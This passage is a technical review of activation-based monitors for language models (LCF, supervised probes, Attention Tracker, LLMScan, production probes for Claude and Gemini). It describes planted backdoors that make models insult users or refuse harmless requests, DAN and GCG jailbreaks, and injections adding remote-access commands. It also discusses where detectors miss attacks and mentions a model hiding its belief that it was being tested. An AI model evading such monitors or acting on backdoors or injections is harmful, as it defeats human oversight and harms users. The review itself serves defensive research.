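The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ describes how the layers' z-scores vary together on ordinary prompts. With up to 48 layers and only 200 prompts, a direct estimate would be unreliable, so LCF uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard method that pulls the estimate partway towards a matrix in which layers are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Each clean prompt is scored with a covariance estimated from the other 199, and the alarm threshold is the score that 90% of them stay below. If a new prompt's score exceeds the threshold, a fixed safety message replaces the reply. The calculation slows the model by less than 0.1%.

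### What the combined score picks up

Suppose there are only two layers, and their z-scores have a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary prompts. The combined score for various prompts would be:

| z-scores at the two layers | Combined score | Score if the layers were uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.11 | 2.83 |
| (2, 0) | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| (2, −2) | 6.32 | 2.83 |

The two layers' z-scores usually rise and fall together, so a rise in both is only mild evidence that an input is unusual. It is very unusual for them to move in opposite directions. Raising the second z-score from 0 to 2 even lowers the combined score.

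Min and colleagues give a different explanation, that an attack spread over several correlated layers produces a high score even if no single layer deviates much. But in the formula, positive correlation lowers the combined score when layers deviate in the same direction by similar amounts. If ten layers all have a z-score of 2 and every pair has a correlation of 0.8, the combined score is only 2.21, compared with 6.32 for ten uncorrelated layers. Shrinkage weakens this effect but does not reverse it. With a correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.8, two layers with z-scores of (2, 2) score 2.16, and two with (2, −2) score 5.35.

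A shift shared by all layers is still detected if it is big enough, so we can't tell from good detection results which explanation is right. But LCF should be better at catching attacks that break the usual agreement between layers than attacks that raise every layer's score a little. In this respect, LCF fits the word "instability" better than its designers' account of it does.

The combined score also stays the same if every z-score changes sign. A prompt with z-scores of (−2, −2) gets the same 2.11 as one with (2, 2), so LCF can flag a prompt because its steps are too close to the average. This could in principle help with texts like the toxic comments that Saghir's distance score ranked as unusually typical.

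### Backdoors

Min and colleagues planted backdoors in four models (Llama-3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B) by fine-tuning them. They used seven kinds of trigger, including the made-up word "BadMagic", the opening "Current year: 2024", and a rewriting of the whole prompt in archaic English. Each trigger made the model either insult the user or refuse a harmless request, which gives 56 combinations of model, trigger and behaviour.

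The table shows the average share of triggered prompts on which the attack still succeeded, and the false positive rate. For comparison, it includes results for a version that uses only the third-to-last layer.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, LCF | Ordinary prompts flagged, LCF | Attacks that succeeded, one layer | Ordinary prompts flagged, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 9.4% (4.2% with one exclusion) | 12% | 9.7% | 12% |
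| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 15% | 14.2% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 15% | 0.1% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.8% (1.3% with one exclusion) | 16% | 8.2% | 11% |

The two exclusions involve the same attack, which picks one of several triggers at random and makes the model insult the user. LCF missed about 77% of these attacks on Llama-3 and the larger Qwen. Min and colleagues leave these results out of their headline averages because both models also behaved as if triggered on clean prompts, so there was little difference to detect. Excluding them is reasonable for a method that assumes a dormant backdoor, and a customer would probably notice a model that insults people without a trigger. But these are the two worst results, so the averages with and without them are both worth knowing.

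Using all the layers made a large difference on only one model, the smaller Qwen. On that model, the single layer missed 70% of the attacks that caused refusals after the words "Discussing OpenAI", while LCF missed none. On the other three models, the single layer did about as well as LCF overall and raised no more false alarms. On one Llama-3 backdoor that combines several triggers, it missed 0.5% of attacks, while LCF missed 30%. Pooling the layers can evidently hide a strong signal from one of them. The main advantage of pooling is that nobody has to guess which layer to monitor.

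CleanGen is a defence that compares the model's token probabilities with those of a trusted reference model. It let through fewer attacks than LCF on Llama-3 (1.3% against 4.2%, with the exclusion) but more on the smaller Qwen (3.7% against 0.9%) and Gemma (12.3% against 0.7%). It also requires running the reference model, which the user of a downloaded model may not have. However, CleanGen left only 2–4% of replies to clean prompts incoherent, whereas LCF withholds 12–16% of such replies.

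### Jailbreaks and plain harmful requests

For jailbreaks, Min and colleagues applied LCF to the original models, without backdoors. DAN prompts tell the model to play an AI that can "do anything now", and the role-play prompts ask more gently for help with a creative exercise. As a control, the researchers included 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak around them. These are the shares of prompts that LCF flagged:

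| Prompts | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Optimized suffixes (GCG) | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful requests alone | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Ordinary prompts | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

The DAN and role-play tests had only 50 prompts each, so a detector that caught all 50 in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 6%. The rates also count every jailbreak prompt, whether or not the model would have complied.

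The control in the table was plain harmful requests, which do not manipulate the model. LCF still flagged them much more often than ordinary prompts on every model, and nearly as often as jailbreaks on the larger Qwen. Min and colleagues suggest that a bigger model represents harmful content more distinctly. But the harmful requests also differ from the calibration prompts in topic and style, and the larger Qwen's detector had the most false alarms, so it may be more sensitive to anything unfamiliar. Testing LCF on JailbreakBench's borderline prompts, on which the entropy trends failed, would help distinguish the two explanations.

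### Prompt injections

The injection test used BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in outside content. Min and colleagues took 100 emails and 100 programming questions and made two injected versions of each. One contained a harmless but unwanted instruction, such as to answer in a cipher, and the other contained malicious code.

LCF caught every text injection in both settings on all four models, with false positive rates of 13–19%. In one example on Llama-3, an email about a $600 payment scored 3.5 against a threshold of 5.2, and adding an instruction to answer in a cipher raised the score to 19.0. LCF detected malicious code just as easily in emails, where code is out of place. In programming questions, it caught 43% of the malicious code on Llama-3, 88% on the smaller Qwen, 91% on Gemma and 100% on the larger Qwen. Malicious code evidently does not always disturb the layers when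 the rest of the prompt is also code. The score of one programming question on Llama-3 fell from 4.2 to 3.7 when an injection told the model to insert a command giving an attacker remote access.

An injection makes a prompt longer, so Min and colleagues checked whether length explained the results. Longer injections raised the score less than shorter ones in all eight combinations of model and setting, with correlations from −0.17 to −0.67. After adjusting for length, they report that the effect was even larger. (Their text says three to seven times larger, but their own figures give 1.5 to 5.2 times.)

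The negative correlation between length and score rules out the possibility that more text simply means a higher score. Inserting any unrelated sentence could still raise the score, because every comparison was between an injected prompt and one with nothing added. If any addition raised the score by 15 points, minus a little for each extra word, harmless additions would set off the alarm and the correlation would still be negative. Like the earlier tuned-lens experiments, these lacked a control with a harmless sentence in the same place.

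### One method, separate monitors

LCF used the same formula for all three kinds of attack, but no single monitor was tested on all three. The backdoor tests used backdoored models, and the other tests used clean ones. For injections, the researchers also recalibrated on clean emails or programming questions, because calibration on general instructions did not transfer to those inputs. A provider whose model receives emails, code and ordinary questions would need either several calibrations or one broad one, and a broad calibration set might widen the normal range enough for some attacks to fall within it.

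False positive rates ranged from about 12% to 22% across the three sets of tests, above the 10% target. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to the small calibration set, but chance errors should sometimes put an average rate below the target, and none was. Part of the cause may be that the leave-one-out step re-estimates only the covariance, not the mean and spread of each coordinate. Each calibration prompt therefore still helps define what counts as a normal step, so it looks slightly more normal than a new prompt does.

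Such rates are too high for a monitor that blocks replies on its own. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, only about one alarm in 150 would be real at a 15% false positive rate, even if the monitor caught every attack.

LCF does not simply detect wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, its AUROC for this task was 0.57 on Llama-3, 0.58 on the smaller Qwen and 0.48 on Gemma. LCF was calibrated on other TruthfulQA questions, so this result does not show how it would score hard questions after calibration on easy ones.

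Min and colleagues interpret the failure geometrically, saying that LCF detects "displacement" of the z-scores but not "dispersion" across layers. On Llama-3, the z-scores varied more across layers for wrong answers than for correct ones (0.75 against 0.67). But the formula responds strongly to some kinds of dispersion, as the score of 6.32 for (2, −2) shows. A simpler explanation is that the difference in spread was small on Llama-3 and absent on Gemma.

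### A more accurate and much slower rival

*LLMScan* (Zhang, Goh and colleagues, 2024) takes a supervised approach to the same range of problems. It skips each layer in turn and records the change in the model's scores for the first word of its reply. It also replaces each token of the prompt with a dash and records the change in a sample of the model's attention patterns. It then uses labelled examples to train a small neural network to recognise one kind of misbehaviour from these changes.

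In its designers' tests, LLMScan had an average AUROC of 0.97 on backdoors and above 0.99 on jailbreaks. The effects of skipping layers were more useful than those of replacing tokens in 39 of 52 comparisons. This is better evidence that the layers carry a usable signal than a correlation with raw hidden states would be, because each effect is measured by intervening on the model.

Min and colleagues ran LLMScan on their own jailbreaks and harmful requests. LLMScan's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00 in every test, while LCF's ranged from 0.65 for plain harmful requests on Llama-3 to 1.00 for DAN prompts on Gemma. On average, LLMScan's AUROC was higher by 0.16 on Llama-3, 0.09 on the smaller Qwen, 0.06 on Gemma and 0.03 on the larger Qwen.

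LLMScan is more accurate than LCF, but it runs the model 65 to 113 times per prompt, which took about 5 to 25 seconds depending on the hardware. LCF needs only the run that the model performs anyway. LLMScan also had labelled examples of every attack it was tested on. All the DAN prompts share a template, so its classifier could have learned to recognise the template. The comparison shows how much less accurate LCF is on known attacks, but an attack that was new to both methods would be a fairer test of a general monitor.

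### Does each attack have its own depth?

Min and colleagues also report that jailbreaks stand out most in early layers, injections in middle layers and backdoors in late ones. If this were a general rule, a monitor could identify the type of attack from the layer where it stood out most. It would also be a good reason to pool all the layers.

Their own data fit the rule only loosely. The layer that best detected a backdoor was in the last third of the model in 34 of the 56 combinations and in the middle third in 19. On Llama-3, it was most often in the middle third. Text injections caused their largest shifts wholly or partly in late layers in four of the eight combinations of model and setting. With the same measure and type of injection, the largest shift on Llama-3 was at layer 9 in emails and at layer 26 in programming questions, so the depth must depend partly on the surrounding task.

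The researchers also used a different measure for each of the three kinds of attack. They used each layer's AUROC for backdoors, the size of the z-scores for jailbreaks, and the change in z-score between the clean and injected versions of a prompt for injections. These measures can rank layers differently. Suppose every attack raises the score at one layer by 3 standard deviations, while at another layer a tenth of attacks raise it by 50 and the rest have no effect. The average shift is larger at the second layer (5 against 3), but the AUROC is far higher at the first (about 0.98 against 0.55).

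The contrast between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests is more convincing because it uses one measure. GCG and DAN prompts produced their largest deviations in layers 0 to 5, while plain harmful requests produced theirs in layers 12 to 23. On Llama, HERALD's harm score also crossed its threshold earlier for jailbreaks than for direct requests. The early layers may be reacting to strange wording and the middle ones to the subject of the request.

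An attack may be easiest to detect at a different layer from the one where it looks strangest. In *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025), classifiers using the attention outputs of GPT-J, an older open model, reached an F1 of 84.5% at layer 4 and 92.5% at layer 16. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) selects the layer for its jailbreak detector only from the second half of the network, on the grounds that early layers reflect surface features. Nikolenko and colleagues found that entropy trends worked best between about 50% and 85% of the way through the network, while average entropy was most useful at the last layer.

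In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the layers that register a prompt injection from the layers that control the response. They told five models to act as a company's customer service agent, then gave them instructions to break that role. In Qwen3 4B, a probe could tell attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer.

They then took prompts the model complied with and replaced the last token's hidden state, one layer at a time, with its average from prompts the model resisted. This had little effect through layer 18 of 36, but at layer 24 it turned about 90% of the compliant replies into refusals. In all five models, the effect was weak in roughly the first 40% of the layers and peaked between 63% and 91% of the way through. The instruction to comply builds up in the layers before layer 24 and passes through it,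 since replacing only that layer's own contributions changed far fewer replies.

A detector at layer 24 had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.888 at layer 1 and 0.892 at layer 36. When attackers swapped letters for similar-looking digits, the detector at layer 1 caught only 13% of attacks, while the other two caught all of them. This is a good reason not to rely on early layers, even though the attack is already visible there. Wen and colleagues conclude that the best layer for detection is the one with the most control over the reply, but three layers are too few to establish this. The replacement effect was also much weaker on more varied attacks (about 12%) and in models that reason step by step before answering.

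A backdoor can involve several depths of a network at once. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. The models combined information about the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, much earlier than the late band of layers that Min and colleagues describe.

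Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model:

- In layers 3 to 7, attention combines the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position.
- Through the middle layers, the signal persists, but probes trained to distinguish French from English mostly classify the state as English.
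- At the last layer, the signal becomes a preference for French words. That layer's feed-forward part accounts for about 62% of the total effect.

This backdoor would therefore appear in early layers if a study looked for the trigger, but in late layers if it looked for the effect on the output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar division in 1- and 8-billion-parameter models. The features that responded most reliably to the trigger were good detectors, but switching them off rarely stopped the models from changing language.

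These results suggest that the depth at which a signal appears depends on the combination of attack, model, task and measure, not on the attack alone. Gupta and Tembey similarly argue that an injected instruction being present, attention being diverted towards it and the model recognising it are different properties, and that a detector may pick up one without the others. Monitoring all the layers is still sensible when nobody knows which one to monitor, but the layer with the strongest signal is weak evidence about the type of attack.

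The language-switching backdoors also pose a problem that scoring more layers may not solve. Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger relies on many of the same attention components that the model uses for ordinary French and German text. They warn that detectors looking for unusual activations may miss backdoors planted during the original training, because these can use the model's normal components. All 56 backdoors LCF was tested on came from later fine-tuning, so its results don't show whether it would catch one planted during the original training.

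## How do other activation-based detectors compare?

LCF follows an input through every layer. Many other detectors also read a model's activations, meaning the hidden states, attention patterns and other numbers it computes while producing an answer, but most of them look at one layer and need very little compute. A layerwise score is worth using only if it catches inputs they miss or works where they cannot.

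### Distance at one layer

The simplest alternative measures how far a prompt's hidden state at one layer lies from those of ordinary prompts. Belrose and colleagues did this with a variant of Mahalanobis distance, which measures from the average. A nearest-neighbour score instead stores the hidden states of many ordinary prompts and uses the distance to the $k$-th closest of them, $h_{(k)}$:

$$s_k(x) = \lVert h(x) - h_{(k)} \rVert.$$

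The two scores can disagree when ordinary prompts form separate groups. Suppose an assistant receives emails and code, and its hidden states have one coordinate, which is near −3 for emails and near 3 for code. A prompt at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the lowest possible, because it sits at the average. Its nearest neighbours are about three units away, so the nearest-neighbour score would flag it. The nearest-neighbour score could therefore help with mixed traffic, for which LCF needed separate calibrations, but the search takes more time and memory as the stored collection grows.

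Both distances respond to anything unusual, harmful or not. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried a more targeted method that also needs no labels. They chose individual neurons, small units inside the layers, based partly on the passages that activate each one most strongly. In open models, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

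### Learning from labelled examples

A supervised probe learns from labelled prompts which direction in the hidden states separates attacks from other inputs. The usual form is

$$p(x) = \sigma(w^\top h(x) + b),$$

where training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD-SLM*, used a classifier with a curved boundary instead of a flat one. It reads the last token's hidden state at whichever layer gave the best results, and it refuses a flagged prompt before the model writes anything.

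They also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions and concluded that jailbreaks are visible at every layer, with optimized attacks further from benign prompts than plain harmful requests are. But in their tests, GCG suffixes succeeded on fewer than 1% of requests in six of seven small models, while AutoDAN succeeded on at least 98% in all seven. A detector tested on such GCG prompts would get credit for catching attacks that hardly ever work.

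Another approach uses the direction associated with refusal. It subtracts the average hidden state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, and scores a new prompt by the cosine of its angle to the result:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad s(x) = \cos\angle(h(x), r).$$

HERALD's harm direction refines this approach. HiddenDetect is a detector of this kind, and it caught fewer attacks than MTK in the test by Zhang and colleagues. A weakness of the approach is that jailbreaks succeed by preventing a refusal, so the most effective ones may look least like requests the model refuses.

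A single direction may also be too few to detect all jailbreaks. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that jailbreaks fall into two groups that lie in nearly perpendicular directions, one with elaborate wrappers and the other with direct requests. If the directions were exactly perpendicular, a detector aligned with one would give prompts along the other a score of zero, and a detector halfway between them would give prompts along either one a score of only 0.71.

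### Attention, batches and reasons

Attention Tracker, which Hung and colleagues proposed in 2025, looks for attention moving away from the user's instruction. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Some heads normally attend to the user's instruction but shift towards an injected one. Attention Tracker identifies these heads with a set of synthetic attacks, then averages the attention that the prompt's last token pays to the user's instruction:

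$$A(x) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{m \in H}\sum_{t \in I} a_{m,t}(x).$$

Here $H$ is the set of selected heads, $I$ is the set of tokens in the user's instruction, and $a_{m,t}$ is the share of head $m$'s attention that goes to token $t$. If three heads give the instruction 60%, 50% and 70% of their attention on a clean prompt, $A$ is 0.6. If an injection cuts these shares to 20%, 10% and 30%, $A$ falls to 0.2. The method requires identifying which part of the prompt is the user's instruction, so it suits injections in outside content better than jailbreaks that the user writes.

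The ICML paper tests incoming prompts as a batch rather than one at a time, checking whether their hidden states have the same distribution as an attack-free reference set. Suppose ordinary prompts have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 5% of incoming prompts are attacks that score 2 points higher. A score of 2 is too common among ordinary prompts to justify an alarm. But the attacks raise the batch average by 0.1, which is about 3.2 standard errors in a batch of 1,000 prompts and 1 standard error in a batch of 100.

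The proposed test learns which features of the hidden states to compare and returns those features with its result, which gives investigators a starting point. It does not identify which prompt to block. An innocent change in traffic, such as students arriving at the start of term, would also change the distribution.

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model produced its output for the usual reasons. Paul Christiano set out the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). For example, a camera in a vault normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief tapes a photograph over the lens, the camera shows the same picture for a different reason. A mechanistic detector would start from an explanation of the model's behaviour on trusted inputs and raise an alarm when that explanation no longer accounts for the output. It would flag an ordinary-looking phrase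 that sets off a backdoor, but not an unfamiliar question that the model answers in the familiar way.

This is closer to what a defender wants than any measure of unusual activations, but it requires an explanation of the normal mechanism. Layerwise scores are a rough substitute, because using them assumes that an unusual sequence of hidden states indicates an unusual reason for the output. LLMScan comes closer by measuring how much the output depends on each layer. Kulumba and colleagues' work tracing a single language-switching trigger suggests how much effort a full explanation would take.

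| Detector | Layers read | Needed beforehand | Cost per prompt | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance or nearest neighbours | One | Ordinary prompts | Very low; higher with many stored prompts | Anything unusual |
| Supervised probe | Usually one | Labelled examples | Very low | Whatever the labels describe |
| Refusal direction | One or several | Harmful and harmless requests | Very low | Harm that the model recognizes |
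| Attention Tracker | Selected attention heads | Synthetic attacks, position of the user's instruction | Low | Diverted attention |
| Batch test | Hidden states of many prompts | Attack-free prompts | Depends on batch size | A change in traffic |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Potentially all | Trusted inputs and an explanation of the behaviour | Potentially very high | Outputs with unusual causes |
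| LCF | All | Ordinary prompts | Less than 0.1% | Unusual steps between layers |

### A probe for exposure to injections

Supervised probes have the strongest results of these alternatives. In AI agents, which use tools such as email and web search, injections usually reach the agent through a tool's output. Dong, Liu and colleagues (August 2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained and tested probes on such agents to recognise exposure, meaning that the latest tool result contains an injected instruction, whether or not the agent follows it.

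They ran eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in settings such as banking and travel. Before each agent response, they recorded the model's hidden state just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. They trained a separate linear probe for each layer on 8 combinations of setting, attack and agent instructions. The strictest test used 16 combinations in which the setting, attack and instructions were all new.

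The best layer's AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across the models, while random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. Model size made little difference, with 0.979 for the smallest model and 0.977 for the largest. The probes needed little data. On Qwen3-8B, 256 examples gave an AUROC of 0.909, and on the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, training on one combination instead of eight lowered the AUROC only from 0.949 to 0.944.

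The best layer was hard to predict. It was layer 2 of 32 in one Qwen model, layer 18 of 64 in a larger one and layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. Dong and colleagues chose each layer using the same held-out data they report results on, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. However, neighbouring layers usually carried the signal too.

Another concern is that position in the conversation largely predicts the correct answer in standard tests of agent probes. Dong and colleagues use the gap between training and held-out results to measure how much a probe relies on shortcuts. This gap would reveal a shortcut found only in the training settings, but not one shared by all AgentDojo settings. More reassuringly, the Qwen3-8B probe had an AUROC of 0.965 on a mixture of two other benchmarks without retraining.

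An agent can follow an injection even when a probe detects it in the agent's activations. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of them, the model's written reasoning identified the risk but the model took no defensive action, and in another 30.9% the reasoning never mentioned the risk. The signal predates assistant training, since probes on the base versions of two Qwen models reached 0.964 and 0.945.

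When the probe's score exceeded 0.5, the researchers inserted a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the success rate of difficult attacks from 47.2% to 2.9%, and the model completed 69.1% of its ordinary tasks, about as many as without the defence. Inserting the warning at every turn protected the model about as well but lowered the share of completed tasks to 54.3%. A detector that raises too many false alarms to be used for blocking replies may still be accurate enough to trigger a warning.

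### Five signals on the same attacks

Gupta and Tembey's October 2026 study, which used the Jacobian lens to show that failed injections can be easier to detect than successful ones, also ran four other detectors on the same prompts. Two were a version of the exposure probe and Attention Tracker. The third, PIShield, is a linear probe that reads the last token of the prompt at a single layer and is trained to separate injected prompts from clean ones. The fourth, based on research into "role confusion", measures how closely the model's representation of outside text resembles its representation of a system message, the trusted instructions from an application's developer.

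The table gives the AUROC for successful and failed attacks separately, each against the same 1,000 harmless prompts in a matching format:

| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
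| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

On Qwen, Attention Tracker and PIShield have almost the same overall AUROC, 0.794 and 0.793, but Attention Tracker is much better at detecting successful attacks and PIShield is much better at detecting failed ones. Their overall scores are close because 40% of the attacks in the test succeeded. If each detector's AUROC on successful and failed attacks stayed the same but only 10% of attacks succeeded, PIShield would lead by 0.872 to 0.717. If 90% succeeded, Attention Tracker would lead by 0.923 to 0.663. A ranking by overall AUROC can therefore depend as much on the mix of attacks in the test as on the detectors.

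Gupta and Tembey attribute the pattern to what each detector measures. PIShield and the Jacobian lens may respond most strongly to blatant injections, which the model tends to reject. To follow an injection, the model has to use the outside text while preparing its reply, and attention shows this fairly directly. They cite two other findings consistent with this explanation. In the original research on role confusion, the success rate of injections rose from 2% for the attacks the model represented least like a user's message to 70% for those it represented most like one. In a study of a defence called BASIS, a detector separated injected from clean prompts perfectly, but its score predicted which injections would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with an average of 0.953 for a probe trained on injection success.

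The explanation doesn't account for every result in the table. PIShield and the exposure probe both learn to detect whether an injection is present from hidden states at the end of the prompt, yet they show opposite patterns. Differences in training data, layer or exact token position must matter as well.

The wording of the attacks may also matter. The stronger versions that replaced some failed attacks add a directive that presents the injected instruction as authoritative. These versions make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. The exposure probe's advantage on successful attacks is 0.239 on Gemma and 0.061 on Qwen, so the directive may account for part of its advantage on Gemma. Attention Tracker's advantage is about the same on both models (0.251 and 0.259), so the directive is unlikely to explain it.

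### Presence, recognition and success

A detector can target the presence of an injected instruction, the model's recognition of it as an attack, or the attack's success, and each is useful for a different decision. A provider looking for accounts that repeatedly try to break its safeguards wants to see failed attempts. For deciding whether to let an agent send an email, the attack's success matters most. Detecting every embedded instruction would serve neither purpose well, because ordinary documents contain many instructions.

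Layerwise instability doesn't correspond exactly to any of these. If irregular steps come from a conflict between complying and refusing, they should be most pronounced when the two tendencies are closely matched. A blatant attack that the model refuses at once and a subtle one that it obeys at once could both produce a smooth trajectory. However, LCF's formula measures departures from the calibration prompts, not conflict, so it most likely tracks the presence of an attack, along with unusual topics and formats. LCF's reported detection results on jailbreaks and injections do not separate successful attacks from failed ones.

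A detector that reads only the prompt can at best estimate the chance that an injection will succeed, because a model normally picks its words partly at random. The same injection may succeed in one reply and fail in the next, even though the hidden states before the reply are identical. This may be one reason why, in a comparison on Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues' exposure probes reached AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976, while probes trained on attack success reached only 0.825 to 0.891.

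An injection causes damage when it succeeds, so success is the most valuable thing to detect. But a score learned only from ordinary prompts has no examples of successful attacks to learn from. It can reasonably serve as a detector of unusual inputs, provided its tests separately report how many of the successful attacks it catches.

### When do several layers beat one?

Among detectors that learn only from ordinary inputs, those using a single layer have often done as well as or better than those using several. Plain Mahalanobis distance beat BLOOD in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and distance at one middle layer did at least as well as the tuned lens on eight of nine sets of injected questions. LCF clearly outperformed its own single-layer version on only one of four models. Extra layers helped more when they supplemented a good single-layer score. For example, adding transition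 surprise to Mahalanobis++ reduced its false positive rate by about 4 percentage points.

Using more layers has helped more consistently when detectors are trained on labelled examples. Geometry-Lite caught more unsafe prompts than the best single-layer probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a Claude model. A linear probe trained on the concatenated hidden states of all layers missed about 1.4% of attacks when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Probes that used fewer layers did consistently worse.

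This is good evidence for reading several layers, but not for tracking changes between them. A linear probe on all the layers can measure the change in a coordinate by giving it a weight of 1 at one layer and −1 at the layer before. It can also add up evidence from each layer without using those changes. To show that changes matter in themselves, a layerwise score would have to outperform such a probe trained on the same data. In the closest existing test, by Sim and Park, features describing change added almost nothing to the position features.

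Using several layers should help most when different attacks leave traces at different depths, when the evidence disappears in later layers, or when nobody knows which layer to monitor. The last situation is common, as the best layer for exposure varied widely between models. Wen and colleagues' injection detector was also much more accurate at a well-chosen layer than near either end of the network. Searching for the best layer requires labelled attacks, so pooling layers is more attractive for a method like LCF that works without them.

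Tracking the sequence of layers would add information if each layer looked normal on its own but the combination did not. LCF's combined score is in principle sensitive to such cases because it reacts strongly when two layers that normally agree move in opposite directions. Its published tests don't show how many attacks it catches this way.

### What laboratories run in production

The detectors that laboratories describe using on real traffic are supervised probes. In Cunningham and colleagues' system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe scores every conversation, including the reply as the model generates it. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Because the probe detects dangerous content, it can catch a successful jailbreak without identifying the method used.

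Training such a probe raises a problem that detectors reading only the prompt avoid. Each training exchange has one label, but a harmful exchange may begin with harmless text, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag that text. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and then weight each position $t$ in the training objective by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'})},$$

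where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. A position with a score of 3 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe can therefore give a low score to a harmless opening with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange is costly.

The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the hidden states. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, reading every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. In Anthropic's tests, the probe was nearly as good as the Haiku classifier, and combining them worked better than using either alone because they made fairly different mistakes.

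Anthropic ran the whole system on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a "shadow deployment", in which a system records its decisions without enforcing them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. LCF's false positive rates of 12–22% would be unacceptable if every flagged input were refused, but as the first stage of a system like this one, LCF would only send two to four times as many conversations to the second classifier as the probe did. LCF would then have to catch enough attacks that a probe misses to justify the extra computation.

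Google DeepMind's probes read a single layer from the middle of the model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. The main difficulty they report is combining evidence across tokens in very long prompts. They trained most probes on short prompts and then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, most of it computer code:

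| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe, learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens (20 heads) | 0.0% | 82.1% | 6.0% |
| Selected probe, highest-scoring stretch of 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
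| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% |

Averaging token scores across a long prompt hides a short harmful request. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and 900,000 ordinary ones score −1 each, the average is still about −1. Taking the maximum score solves this, but then any single token can cause a false alarm. The selected probe averages scores over short stretches of tokens and takes the highest average, which avoids most missed requests and most false alarms.

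This matters for layerwise detectors because MTK, HERALD and LCF read only the last token of the prompt. Their tests used far shorter prompts, so they do not show whether the last hidden state would still contain usable evidence of a brief attack hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier. Reading more tokens would bring back the problem of combining scores, with one for each layer at each token.

Kramár and colleagues also recommend a two-stage system. When their probe passed only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined system had a lower error than Flash alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much, although the error bars are wide. Neither company's paper describes a production detector that scores how hidden states change from layer to layer.

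Anthropic is also developing tools that do more than classify. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A layerwise anomaly score could at most have indicated that those inputs were unusual.

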